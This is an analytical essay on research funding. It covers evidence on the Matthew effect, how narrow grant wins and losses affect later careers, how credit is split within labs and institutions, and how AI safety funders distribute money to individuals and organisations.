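Rapid grants also help researchers less than long appointments do. Asparouhova found that recipients were delighted with rapid grants, but had to start thinking about their next source of money almost as soon as the first payment arrived. She interviewed funders, administrators and recipients, and rejected applicants might have been less enthusiastic. Schmidt Futures supported her research, and she had received a grant from another of Cowen's programmes.

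### Have they found overlooked talent?

Private money for science doesn't usually go to unknown people. Asparouhova cites a 2022 analysis of American tax filings that found philanthropic funding was as concentrated as federal funding, and that two thirds of grants went to the same recipients the following year. Several of the new funders say they support what others miss. They may be right about ideas, but there is much less evidence that they find people nobody else had noticed.

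The idea for SalivaDirect had trouble finding money, but the people behind it worked at one of the richest universities in the world. The Hypothesis Fund's recipients also often had prior recognition. Melanie McReynolds already had a major early-career award from the NSF and a fellowship from HHMI when she won her grant in 2026, according to Penn State's *Melanie McReynolds awarded Hypothesis Fund seed grant* (2026). Eviatar Yemini, at UMass Chan, had won a neuroscience fellowship the year before his Hypothesis Fund grant. In both cases, a scout backed an early idea from someone other selection panels had already chosen.

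Scouts seem to look beyond the most famous universities. Joseph Mougous, at the University of Washington, chose a microbiologist at the University of Kentucky, and another scout chose McReynolds at Penn State. But these examples come from a handful of press releases by the winners' universities, so they can't show how scouts choose in general.

Schmidt Sciences' 35 Polymaths listed in 2025 worked at 28 institutions in nine countries, a wider spread than one might expect from an elite prize. The limit on nominations probably helps, because a university that can nominate only two people can't win many places in a year. But Schmidt Sciences chose which institutions and individuals to ask for nominations, so an equally good scientist at a university it didn't ask would need a personal nomination. Arc's Innovation Investigators come from a much narrower pool, the faculty of three famous universities,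 so even careful selection can't find scientists who work elsewhere.

Impetus has the best evidence of being open to people without status. In its first round it funded 15% of applications overall, but 26% of those from students and recent PhDs and 16% of those from postdoctoral researchers. The rate for applicants from outside academia was 9.6%, which could reflect weaker proposals or reviewers' doubts about outsiders. The percentages don't show how many people were in each group. Still, few of these applicants could have led an NIH project grant, and none would have been eligible for a Polymath award. Over all three rounds, more than 20% of Impetus's recipients were new to research on ageing.

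An open call doesn't remove the advantage of being known, however. ACX Grants funded 42 of its 654 applications in 2025. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), Alexander told rejected applicants that many of them had great ideas. He said some were rejected because the evaluators couldn't examine the idea deeply enough to feel comfortable supporting it, and others because of complicated conflicts of interest. The first problem is worse for strangers, since an evaluator who is short of time can't ask a trusted friend about someone neither of them has met.

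## Does selection on reputation reward ability or earlier success?

An evaluator who can't examine every idea closely will give some weight to who proposed it. But a researcher's reputation may owe a lot to earlier recognition that could easily have gone to someone else. The sociologist Robert Merton described this problem in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), drawing on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly suggested that eminent scientists get more credit than their work deserves. Merton argued that little-known scientists get too little credit for comparable work. He called this pattern the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have much.

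Merton also pointed out that prizes turn small differences into large ones. The French Academy has only 40 members, so over the centuries it has left out many people as talented as those it admitted. Merton said they occupied the "forty-first chair". The fortieth member may end up with far more prestige than the person who just missed out, even if nobody could have judged beforehand which of them was better.

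Successful people often succeed again, and this alone doesn't show that anything is wrong with how they were selected. Past recognition could predict later success for three reasons. It may be evidence of ability, because judges rewarded good work. It may bring money, students and equipment that help the researcher do better work. Or it may bias later judges, so that they rate the same work more highly when it comes from someone well known.

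A funder should welcome the first, and *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* accepts that some Matthew effect is appropriate if researchers really differ in quality. The second produces real research, but another researcher with the same resources might have done as well. The third doesn't help a funder predict who will do good work.

### What a famous appointment did for old papers

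The HHMI prestige study isolates the third route by looking only at papers published before HHMI appointed the author. For each paper, Azoulay and colleagues looked for a match by an early-career prize winner. The match had to come from the same journal and year, have a similar number of authors, list the scientist in the same position, and have almost the same number of citations each year up to the appointment. They found a match for 3,636 of the 7,469 papers.

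MIT News' *How the Matthew effect helps some scientific papers gain popularity* reports an average gain of 12%. In the 2012 working paper, 12% is instead the advantage of papers written after the appointment, which could also reflect HHMI's money. But its averages for the older papers imply a similar gain, about 11% more citations over the ten years after appointment.

That average combines very different effects for older and newer papers. Papers published two or more years before the appointment showed no clear gain in the main comparison. Those from the year just before it received about 24 extra citations over ten years, a gain of about 35% over the average control paper's 68. These newer papers made up only 15% of the sample but seem to account for most of the extra citations. Readers had presumably already judged the older papers, so the author's new title made little difference.

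For papers from that last year, the gain also depended on how much readers already knew about the paper and its author. The table gives the extra citations per year implied by the study's regressions.

| What varied | Where quality was harder to judge | Where it was easier to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Journal's prestige | 2.6 (lower) | 1.3 (higher) |
| Age of the paper's topic | 2.3 (newer) | 0.8 (older) |
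| Earlier work the paper cited | 3.5 (more from other fields) | 0.9 (more from its own field) |
| Author's citations before appointment | 2.9 (fewer) | 0.3 (more) |
| Author's age | 5.2 (younger) | 1.6 (older) |

The five estimates are imprecise, but all are in the same direction. The study also covers a narrow range of status, because the controls had won prizes too. A first award could have a larger effect on an unknown scientist than an HHMI appointment has on one who is already distinguished.

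Azoulay and colleagues describe a natural experiment with a similar result. Simcoe and Waguespack studied proposals for internet standards, where "et al." sometimes hid an author's name more or less at random. Proposals lost more downloads when the hidden name was prominent.

### Why this matters more in a young field

A young field has most of the features in the table's middle column. Its topics are new, it borrows from several disciplines, it has few established journals, and many of its researchers have short records. Reputation therefore probably has more influence there than in a mature field such as biochemistry.

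Giving reputation more weight when work is hard to judge can be perfectly sensible. Suppose a reviewer has two independent estimates of an applicant's ability, one from reputation and one from reading the proposal. If v is the variance of the error in each estimate, the best weight to put on reputation is

v(proposal) / (v(proposal) + v(reputation)).

If the proposal and the applicant's reputation are equally reliable, each should get half the weight. If proposals become harder to judge and the variance of their error triples, reputation should get three quarters. But reputations in a young field come from people who had the same trouble judging the work. If the variance of reputation's error has also tripled, reputation should still get only half the weight, even though proposals are harder to judge.

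### The Dutch near misses

The prestige study measured citations, so it can't show whether status also attracts money. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt examined this in *The Matthew effect in science funding* (2018). They studied the Netherlands, where the national research council gives recent PhDs early-career grants of €250,000. The council ranks applicants and funds them strictly in rank order.

The researchers compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers, and followed their later careers.

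| Later outcome | Near wins | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the council's mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Held a full professorship in 2018 | 28% | 19% |

After eight years, the near wins had received more than twice as much from the main Dutch and European grants as the near misses, a difference of about €180,000, not counting the first grant. Neighbouring ranks elsewhere in the list showed no such gap, so a difference in ability is unlikely to explain it.

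The near misses won fewer mid-career grants partly because fewer of them applied. Bol and colleagues found that leaving academia or moving abroad didn't explain this. The figures in the table imply that about 44% of the near wins who applied got a grant, compared with 25% of the near misses who applied. If the near misses had applied as often as the near wins but kept their own success rate, about 15% of all near misses would have won a grant, which would have closed just under a third of the gap between the groups.

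The rest of the gap came from a higher success rate among near wins who applied. The first grant doesn't seem to have raised that rate by making them more productive, because publications, citations and the h-index showed no jump at the funding line. The earlier win may have impressed later reviewers, who can often see past grants and have to judge the applicant's promise when they review personal grants. The grant may also have given winners time to write a better second proposal. The study can't distinguish between these two explanations, and only the effect on reviewers is a bias in how they judge equal work.

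### Does rejection make scientists better?

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, reported a result that at first seems to contradict the Matthew effect. They compared 561 scientists who narrowly won an R01 grant with 623 who narrowly missed one. All had applied between 1990 and 2005, within three years of their first application to the NIH. Before the decision, the two groups were statistically indistinguishable on 11 characteristics, including publications, citations and institutions. The winners then received an average of $1.3 million over five years.

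The researchers estimated that one near miss raised an applicant's chance of permanently disappearing from the NIH system by 12.6 percentage points. But among those who stayed, 16.1% of the near misses' papers in the first five years were in the most-cited 5% for their field and year, compared with 13.3% for the near wins. The two groups published about the same number of papers, even though the near misses had less NIH money at first.

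Wang and colleagues tested whether the near misses did better only because rejection had driven out the weaker scientists. They removed near wins who had published many papers but few hits until the same share of each group remained, which made the remaining near wins look as good as possible. The near misses still did better. The researchers concluded that the setback had probably improved those who persevered, perhaps by teaching them something or making them work harder.

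Wang and colleagues couldn't explain the gap. They checked whether near misses had changed topics, institutions or collaborators, but none of these changes accounted for it. They found some evidence of a shift towards fashionable topics, but adjusting for this made no difference. They also compared the near misses with clear winners, whose scores had been well above the line. The clear winners had much better records beforehand, but over the next ten years the two groups' papers did about equally well. This could mean that the near misses improved, or that only those having a good decade were still in the comparison.

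### The replication

*The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, a much larger study led by Vincent Traag of the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), has since tested both findings. It used 109,624 applications to 14 programmes at six funders in Canada, Austria, Luxembourg and Britain. Most of these programmes had no strict cut-off score, so the team estimated one and compared the five applicants closest to it on each side.

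Across all applicants, 26% of those who won early-career funding later won more from the same funder, compared with 15% of those who did not. Among applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%. This suggests that most of the 11-point gap came from differences that existed before the first decision, as one would expect if past success is mainly evidence of ability. A small Matthew effect, in which early success itself leads to later success, remained, though the team estimated a roughly 9% chance that the true difference near the cutoff favored the near misses. The result varied by funder. In Luxembourg, 46% of near wins and 14% of near misses won later funding, while at Canada's health research funder the near misses did better.

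Traag's team therefore also modelled every applicant, estimating their quality from review scores and citations. For an applicant of average estimated quality, the chance of applying again within five years was 36% after a win and 29% after a rejection. An earlier win did not reliably raise review scores. In this model, the Matthew effect comes mostly from winners applying again more often, and hardly at all from reviewers favouring them. This suggests less favouritism by reviewers than the Dutch study does, though the result depends on the model's estimates of quality. One of the paper's public reviewers called the evidence for the Matthew effect very strong. That seems fair for the difference in application rates, but too generous for the comparison near the funding line.

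The team found weaker support for the setback effect. Near misses who reapplied had more highly cited papers between their two applications. But among everyone near the line, including people who never reapplied, the two groups' later papers were cited about equally. RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect' in science* attributes the earlier result to selection, because rejected researchers are more likely to apply again if their work has gone well in the meantime.

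An invented example shows how this could also go undetected by the test that Wang and colleagues used. It has 100 near wins and 100 near misses. In each group, half have a good five years, in which 20% of their papers are hits, and half have an ordinary five years, in which 10% are. Everyone publishes the same number of papers, and rejection doesn't affect anyone's work. Seventy of the near wins apply again regardless of how their work went, while near misses apply again only if they had a good five years.

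| Who is in the comparison | People | Share of papers that are hits |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses who reapplied | 50 | 20% |
| Near wins who reapplied | 70 | 15% |
| The same near wins after removing the 20 weakest | 50 | 17% |

Removing the weakest near wins makes the groups the same size, but the near misses still look better. Only 35 of the near wins who reapplied had a good five years, so no group of 50 chosen from them could match the near misses.

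Nobody has shown that this happened at the NIH, which was not among the six funders. The replication measured average citations instead of hits, and it couldn't follow people who turned to another funder. Wang and colleagues also got the same result when they counted everyone still publishing, whether or not they sought more NIH money, though people who keep publishing are a selected group too. Another reviewer of the replication suggested that early-career winners often have to start a new line of research, which may attract few citations for several years. Winners would then look worse than rejected applicants for a while, even if rejection had helped no one.

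The selection explanation still seems more likely, so funders should not expect rejection to improve the people they reject. The setback effect appears to come mainly from one of the six funders, the Austrian Science Fund, and it disappeared at every funder when the team used a ten-year gap between applications instead of five.

Under either explanation, however, a narrow grant win years ago is no reason for a funder today to prefer that applicant over one who narrowly lost but is still doing research. Funders also never see the people who narrowly lost and were discouraged from applying again. Traag suggests telling those who narrowly lose how close they came and offering some of them temporary support until they can try again.

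### One paper, two names

These studies can only infer what reviewers thought. An experiment can test it directly by changing only the name on a piece of work. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) did this in *Nobel and novice*, using a finance paper by Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Smith had about 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42. Both also helped run the experiment.

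The editor of the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper. Some invitations named Smith as the corresponding author, some named Inoua, and some named nobody. Smith, the laureate, had an advantage before anyone had read the paper. Among those who replied, 38.5% agreed to review it when they saw his name, compared with 28.5% when they saw Inoua's and 30.7% when they saw no name.

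To test judgements of the paper itself, the researchers used only reviewers whose invitations had named no author, so that Smith's admirers could not distort the result by volunteering in greater numbers. Each reviewer then received the manuscript with one of the two names on it, or with none.

| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision | Recommended acceptance as it stood |
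|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 22.6% | 58.8% | 20.6% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% | 1.8% |
| Inoua | 65.4% | 9.9% | 2.0% |

Using a name as evidence can be rational. Smith really had co-written the paper, and a reader might reasonably trust him on details that were hard to check. But reviewers who saw his name also gave higher ratings on whether the data supported the conclusions, and even on whether the figures and tables were appropriate, which they could see for themselves. Huber and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which a good impression of a person spreads to everything that person does. They think personal loyalty is an unlikely explanation, because few reviewers would have known Smith and the authors would never learn who had reviewed their paper.

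Adding more reviewers would not solve this problem, because a larger panel averages out the quirks of individual reviewers but reinforces a bias they all share. If three reviewers judged the paper independently at these rates, at least two would recommend rejection 13% of the time with Smith's name, 47% with no name and 72% with Inoua's.

The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to grants. The experiment used one paper in one field, and few applicants differ as much in fame as Smith and Inoua. Inoua's disadvantage was also smaller when the invitation named him, because the people who still agreed to review the paper were more lenient. But reviewers can usually check less in a research proposal than in a finished paper, so the applicant's name could matter more.

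The experiment also seems to conflict with the replication, where earlier winners did not reliably get higher scores. Both results could be right if fame sways reviewers but an ordinary early-career grant has little effect on them. Reviewers would not recognise the names of most applicants for a second grant, whereas person-based funders such as HHMI often choose among well-known researchers.

### What a funder can infer from past success

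Good work is evidence of ability, so funders should consider it. But they count the same evidence more than once if they treat the work, a prize for the work, and a grant that a panel awarded because of the prize as three separate achievements.

Suppose one researcher in ten is strong. A strong researcher has a 60% chance of writing an early hit paper, and an ordinary one has a 20% chance. A hit is three times as likely from a strong researcher, so it raises the odds of being strong from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. Now suppose the hit also wins a prize and a grant from committees that looked at nothing else. The probability should stay at 25%. A funder that treats the prize and the grant as new evidence, each as strong as the hit itself, will multiply the odds by three twice more and arrive at 75%. That funder has counted one paper three times, even though an ordinary researcher could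 have produced it by luck.

In practice, committees usually look at more than one paper. If each committee's own judgement was worth a factor of 1.5, the right answer would be about 43%. Li and Agha found that NIH panels' scores predict later output beyond what publication records show, which suggests that an award often adds information about the applicant. It adds most when the winner ranked near the top and almost nothing near the funding line, where the panel could barely separate applicants who won from those who didn't. A funder that wants to use earlier panels' judgements would therefore learn more from an applicant's score or rank than from a list of grants.

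Work done after an award needs a different correction. Suppose the grant raises a strong researcher's chance of a second hit to 80% and an ordinary researcher's to 40%. The strong researcher is then twice as likely to have a second hit, compared with three times as likely without the grant. A second hit is still evidence of ability, but it is weaker because the money made success easier for both. A fair comparison is with other researchers who had similar support. Producing the same work with much less support is stronger evidence of ability.

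Bol draws a stricter conclusion in Chemistry World's *Award success can mean picking up twice the funding over a decade*. He says an earlier win should already be visible in a researcher's publications and citations, so funders should reconsider how much weight they give the win itself. This is a good rule when the earlier win was narrow or the funder knows nothing about how the panel decided. It goes too far when the panel studied the candidate closely. Citations can also reflect the same luck, as the HHMI prestige study showed.

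HHMI's jury in the 1990s took NIH grants as a sign that a candidate could manage a laboratory. That was reasonable if the jury looked at what the candidate had done with the money. Winning the grant showed only that an earlier panel had chosen the application, perhaps by a very small margin.

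## Can good judgement be credited to one person when teams and labs do the work?

Even a jury that reads a candidate's papers closely has to work out whose judgement produced them. The choice of problem may have come from a supervisor, a colleague or an agenda the laboratory set years earlier. The work may also have been possible only because the laboratory had enough staff or computing power. Most papers come with no record of who chose the problem, but Capecchi's 1980 application and the reviewers' reply show that gene targeting was his own choice.

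### What an author list records

In the life sciences, author order helps a little in assigning credit. According to Chandra and Xu (2025), in *Where Discovery Happens*, the first authors usually contributed most to the work and the writing, and the last authors usually run the laboratory. Azoulay and colleagues relied on this convention when they used last-author papers as a sign of independence. But the head of a laboratory is listed last whether the idea was their own or a student's.

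Chandra and Xu divide the credit for each paper equally among the first two and last two authors. For the 2012 paper that showed how to program the CRISPR-Cas9 enzyme to cut chosen DNA, Jinek, Chylinski, Doudna and Charpentier get a quarter each, and the two authors in the middle get nothing. The rule is reasonable for counting output across half a million papers, but it can't show which author first saw that the enzyme was programmable. Mathematicians and many economists list authors alphabetically, so the order of their names doesn't show who contributed most.

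Many journals also ask authors to state who did what, often using a standard list of 14 roles called CRediT. One role, "conceptualization", comes close to research taste. But authors write these statements themselves, usually with the senior author's approval, and several people can claim the same role. A student who proposed a question and a supervisor who narrowed it to something testable may both be listed under conceptualization. The statements also cover only work that led to a paper, so they leave out decisions to turn down bad projects, which are part of good taste.

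HHMI's jury looked for a major paper without the mentor's name on it. This is a better test than author order because it removes the mentor's direct involvement as an explanation for a candidate's success. Early-career prize committees can hardly use it, because Azoulay and colleagues point out that a scientist's output at that stage is difficult to distinguish from the postdoctoral mentor's. The test can also give candidates credit for other people's ideas. Young scientists often take part of the mentor's programme with them when they leave, so their first independent success may still be the mentor's idea. Once they have their own students, the idea for the major paper may have come from a student. The test can also miss good judgement, since someone who chose problems brilliantly while working for a famous supervisor would fail it.

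### A stable factor for each scientist

A statistical approach looks for what a person's papers have in common. In 2016 Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, proposed that the number of citations a paper receives in its first ten years is

c = Q × p,

where p is the luck of the particular project and Q is a factor that belongs to the scientist and stays the same throughout a career. To estimate Q, they average the logarithms of a scientist's citation counts and subtract the average luck, so one enormous success can't dominate the result.

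They developed the model after finding that a scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their publications. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel prize for his first paper, while John Fenn did his prizewinning work after Yale had forced him to retire. But luck alone couldn't explain why some people kept producing highly cited papers. The main sample was 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years.

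The variance of log Q, the stable factor, was 0.21 and the variance of log p, the luck factor, was 0.93, so Q accounts for only about 18% of the variation between single papers. With equal luck, a scientist one standard deviation above average in Q gets about 1.6 times as many citations as an average one, while a paper one standard deviation above average in luck gets about 2.6 times as many as one with average luck. Several papers reveal more about a scientist's Q than one does because the luck partly averages out. If the luck of each paper is independent, Q accounts for 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.93/n) of the variation between scientists' averages over n papers.

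| Papers in the record | Share of variation that reflects the stable factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 5 | 53% |
| 20 | 82% |

These figures support the claim that something about a scientist lasts. Sinatra and colleagues also compared Q in the first and second halves of 823 long careers, and for 95% of the scientists it changed no more than would be expected by chance.

It is much harder to say what Q measures. In the model as published, each scientist picks a project at random and then improves on it by a factor of Q. Anything that multiplies the impact of all a scientist's papers by the same amount ends up in Q, so Q can include skill at choosing projects, even though the model, taken literally, treats that choice as pure luck and leaves no room for research taste. Someone who always picks projects with twice the usual potential and carries them out with average skill will have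 the same Q as someone who picks average projects and carries them out twice as well.

A permanent job at a rich university could raise Q in the same way. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far Q depends on education or institution, and that the mathematics would be the same if it reflected them. They found that leaving out any individual collaborator made little difference, but that doesn't remove the effect of a whole laboratory. Their sample also consists of scientists who stayed in research, so it offers little evidence about people who left after a few papers.

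### What the critics showed

Simkin (2020), in *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality*, argued that Q might reflect a talent for marketing more than good work. Sinatra and colleagues had presented Q as a good predictor of Nobel prizes. Simkin estimated from their graphs that the sample contained 25 laureates and about 2,890 other scientists. Only five of the 25 scientists with the highest Q were laureates, which gives a correlation of 0.19 between ranking in the top 25 and being a laureate.

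That correlation makes Q look worse than it is. Fewer than 1% of the sample had won a Nobel prize, so five laureates among 25 people is about 23 times as many as random selection would produce. Nobel committees also leave out much excellent work. Simkin's stronger point is that citations measure popularity, and a person can be reliably popular for reasons other than quality.

A second objection is that luck can produce lasting differences if success leads to more success. Misprints that recur from paper to paper suggest that authors copy about 80% of their citations from other papers' reference lists. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) reports that simulations of an upgraded random copying model give results similar to those that Sinatra and colleagues explained with Q. So the fact that some scientists are consistently cited doesn't prove that scientists differ in ability.

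Q may not be constant either. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) argues that a fixed factor describes differences between people well but misses changes within a career, because a person's best works tend to come close together. A funder that assesses a scientist during such a streak will expect too much of the next ten years.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, tried to separate lasting differences from temporary momentum among programmers who publish software packages on the code-sharing site GitHub. They measured a package's impact by how many other packages came to depend on it. If a programmer's packages have similar impact however far apart they are in the career, the cause is probably something lasting. If the similarity fades with distance, it looks more like one success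 temporarily helping the next.

In their main analysis, the lasting factor accounted for about a fifth of the resemblance between successive works. But the data had a gap from 2020 to 2022, and when they handled the gap differently, the share rose to 35% in one half of the sample and 100% in the other. It is therefore unclear how much of the resemblance comes from lasting advantage and how much from momentum, although a lasting factor appeared in every version of the analysis.

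The result also depended on how Ibrahim and Zaki divided credit. The lasting factor explained about 24% of the variation in impact when they divided credit by each person's share of the code changes, but only 12% when they split it equally among the core contributors. They call the factor "positional advantage" because it combines skill with visibility and standing on the platform. That name seems to describe what these methods find better than "ability" does.

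### Learning from changing teams

Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019) used 24 million papers and 3.9 million patents to estimate a score for each person from all the teams that person had joined. The method relies on most researchers working with different people on different papers. If a scientist's papers do well with many co-authors, and those co-authors do less well without the scientist, the scientist probably contributed a lot.

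Suppose three researchers write papers in pairs. Anna and Ben's papers average 10 citations, Anna and Carla's 14, and Ben and Carla's 8. If a pair's result is the simple average of its members' scores, Anna must score 16, Carla 12 and Ben 4. If Anna and Ben had written only with each other, any two scores averaging 10 would have fitted equally well.

The answer also depends on how abilities combine. Ahmadpoor and Jones found that a team's impact was usually close to the harmonic average of its members' scores, which gives more weight to the weaker member. Under that rule, the same three results imply scores of about 21.5 for Anna, 10.4 for Carla and 6.5 for Ben. The ranking is unchanged, but Anna's score is now more than twice Carla's instead of a third higher.

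This method is fairer than giving every author full credit, but it works poorly in the cases a funder most needs to resolve. A student who has published only with one supervisor is like Ben writing only with Anna. People also choose whom to work with, and if Anna saves her best ideas for Carla, Carla's score will be too high. Even a perfect score would measure a person's total contribution, so it couldn't distinguish someone who finds good problems from someone who solves other people's.

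### Two researchers and two labs

Institutions pose a similar problem. Suppose Anna works in Lab 1 and produces six highly cited papers in five years, while Ben works in Lab 2 and produces two. The gap of four papers could be due to Anna, to Lab 1, or to both in any proportion. While both researchers stay in their labs, no amount of data on their papers can settle this, because Anna's results always include Lab 1's contribution.

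Now suppose Ben moves to Lab 1 and produces five papers in the next five years. If he would have produced two again by staying at Lab 2, the move gained him three. That suggests Lab 1 is worth three papers more than Lab 2, and Anna only one more than Ben. But Lab 1 might have hired him because he was about to become more productive, in which case he would have produced more than two papers anyway.

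| What Ben would have produced in Lab 2 if he had stayed | Lab 1's advantage | Anna's original advantage over Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 2 papers | 3 papers | 1 paper |
| 4 papers | 1 paper | 3 papers |

In the second row, most of the original gap was due to Anna. A single move can separate a person's contribution from the lab's only if the reason for the move was unrelated to how the person's work was about to change. A move for a spouse's job would be ideal, while one that followed a bidding war would be nearly useless as evidence.

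### How much does the place matter?

Chandra and Xu applied this reasoning to 25,845 life scientists in the United States who had changed institution once. They counted papers in 15 journals, giving more weight to highly cited papers and prestigious journals. They compared the change in each scientist's output with the difference in average output between the old and new institutions. On average, the change was 50–60% of that difference. Someone who moved to an institution where researchers produced 20% more could expect to produce about 10–12% more.

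They found no sign that movers' output drifted towards the new institution's level in the ten years before the move. This is reassuring, but it can't rule out the problem in the example, because a department may hire someone for promising unpublished results.

The 50–60% figure is a share of the difference between institutions' averages, although the abstract describes it more loosely as a share of a scientist's research output. Two people at the same institution can still differ enormously in output, and an advantage that everyone there shares explains none of that difference.

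The estimate was about 40% when Chandra and Xu counted only first and last authors, who are most likely to have done or led the central work. Their explanation for the effect has also changed. In a 2024 draft, *Productivity Differences in Fundamental Life-Sciences Discovery*, star researchers accounted for 20–25% of the institutional effect, but in the 2025 paper the share was about two thirds. The 2025 paper also reported a larger effect from moving up than from moving down, whereas the abstract of a revised version, *Person and Place Effects in Scientific Discovery*, describes the two as symmetric. The conclusion that places matter is therefore fairly secure, but the reason is less certain.

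Professors at elite universities are probably more productive partly because they have more staff. *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities* (Zhang, Wapman and colleagues, 2022) covers 78,802 American faculty members in 25 disciplines. In fields where professors usually publish with their research groups, the most prestigious tenth of institutions had 4.2 times as many funded students and postdoctoral researchers per professor as the least prestigious tenth. Individual group members were hardly any more productive at the most prestigious institutions, so elite professors seem to have benefited mainly from having larger groups.

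Zhang and colleagues also matched professors who moved to places with more funded researchers to similar professors who moved to places with fewer. Three to four years later, the first set of professors had an average of 0.9 (±0.4) more people in their groups. This supports the idea that the place determines the size of the group, though it doesn't directly show that the papers got better.

Labour probably doesn't fully explain why professors at more prestigious institutions publish more. For each decile increase in institutional prestige, professors published 0.06 more papers a year with group members and 0.04 more without them. Papers without group members therefore made up about two fifths of the increase, more than the study's title suggests.

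Way, Morgan and colleagues (2019), in *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment*, compared matched pairs of faculty in a single field to separate the effect of training at a prestigious institution from the effect of working at one. They concluded that the workplace, rather than selection, drove productivity and prominence. Chandra and Xu do find selection, with more productive scientists tending to work at more productive institutions. But in both studies, a good job helps produce the record that later seems to show the scientist deserved the job.

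A person-based funder should therefore adjust for where the work was done. If two scientists have the same output, the one at the less productive institution has presumably achieved it with less help, so a funder looking for taste, and willing to let its grantees move, should usually prefer that scientist. If one institution's average output is twice the other's, and the place accounts for 50–60% of the difference, the scientist at the less productive institution should produce about 40–50% more than the other when both work in the same place. Luck would reduce that advantage, especially if their records are short. Chandra and Xu instead advise funders to back the scientist at the more productive institution, which would be right if the two were equally able.

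### Credit in alignment research

A paper from a large AI company may have dozens of authors, and the company often sets the agenda as well as supplying the models and computing time. Some experiments require access to unreleased models. A researcher with ordinary judgement can build an impressive list of publications by joining the right team, much as a professor at an elite university benefits from a large group.

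This matters most when a funder pays someone to leave such a company and work independently. The researcher will lose the colleagues and computing power that helped produce their record, so the funder is betting only on what they can take with them. Nobody seems to have estimated how much that is for people leaving AI companies. Comparing their work before and after they leave would be a start, but few people have made the move. They also often leave because they disagree with the company's direction or have an idea they badly want to pursue, and both reasons are closely related to how their work is likely to change.

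Companies also keep some of their safety work private. Someone whose best idea changed how a company trains its models may have no public record of it, while a colleague with a less useful but publishable idea has a well-known paper. A method that relies on published papers would rank the two in the wrong order. Former colleagues may know whose idea was more useful, which is one reason funders ask for references.

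In mentorship programmes, a newcomer typically spends a few months on a project with an established researcher, who often suggests the problem. The newcomer does most of the work and is fairly named first author, but if the mentor chose the problem, the paper mainly shows the mentor's taste. Team-based methods don't help much, because a mentor with ten trainees has ten results to compare, while each trainee may have only one.

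One paper would be weak evidence even if the trainee deserved all the credit. Luck explains most of the variation between single papers in physics, and citations in a field as young as alignment are probably no more reliable. A funder could apply HHMI's test by looking at what the trainee did next without the mentor, particularly if it was something the mentor wouldn't have proposed. The funder could also ask which projects on the mentor's list the trainee rejected, and why.

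AI agents, which can carry out long tasks such as writing code and running experiments, make it even harder to infer researchers' ability from their output. A researcher who can afford to run many agents has an advantage similar to that of a professor with many funded students. But if everyone can afford agents and the agents carry out most of the research, differences in results will depend more on who chose the better question. That would make taste easier to see, unless the agents also suggested the questions.

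There is little evidence yet on which effect is larger. Ibrahim and Zaki compared the same programmers before and after the arrival of AI coding tools and found no detectable change in the weight of the lasting individual factor. Their estimate was imprecise, and they couldn't observe who used AI. The main comparison includes only work begun by September 2023, because they needed two years of data after each piece of work began and their data stopped in September 2025. It therefore covers early coding assistants and has almost no bearing on agents that can run a research project.

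GitHub has since made this kind of study harder by removing the names of individual contributors from its public stream of code changes in October 2025. Ibrahim and Zaki say that nobody can now rebuild such data from public sources. A funder can still read the history of a single public project, but that history shows who submitted the code, and that person may have only typed one sentence to an agent.

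A researcher's contribution is easier to separate from an agent's than from a human assistant's, because people usually give agents instructions in writing. The saved logs can show whether the researcher proposed the hypothesis, picked it from a list the agent had generated, or merely approved the agent's plan. These logs are closer to the record left by Capecchi's application than an author list is. But Capecchi's reviewers wrote down their objections before anyone knew the result, whereas a grant candidate can wait to see which projects worked and submit only those logs.

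## How do alignment funders decide whom to back?

Most AI safety funding goes to organisations, and individual researchers get a small share. The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation that Geoffrey Irving leads.

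### Who gets the money?

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports how much 13 funders expect to give in 2026, about $1.85 billion in total. That sum covers AI policy and training as well as alignment research, and it counts some money twice because funders give through one another. Four of the 13 focus on individuals and small new projects: BlueDot Impact, the GTR AI Safety Fund, the Transformative AI Fund and Manifund itself, an online platform for public grant proposals. Together they expect to give about $33 million, less than 2% of the total. These four also support some organisations, and larger funders support some individuals, but individuals probably get no more than a few per cent overall.

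Counting grants instead of dollars gives a very different result. By 1 November 2026, BlueDot, which began as a training organisation, had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, nearly all of them in 2026. Coefficient's public lists showed 88 grants for 2026, though the lists leave out some of its largest. BlueDot's 1,181 rapid grants averaged about $3,000, enough for travel or a small project. Its 95 grants to people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity averaged about $59,000.

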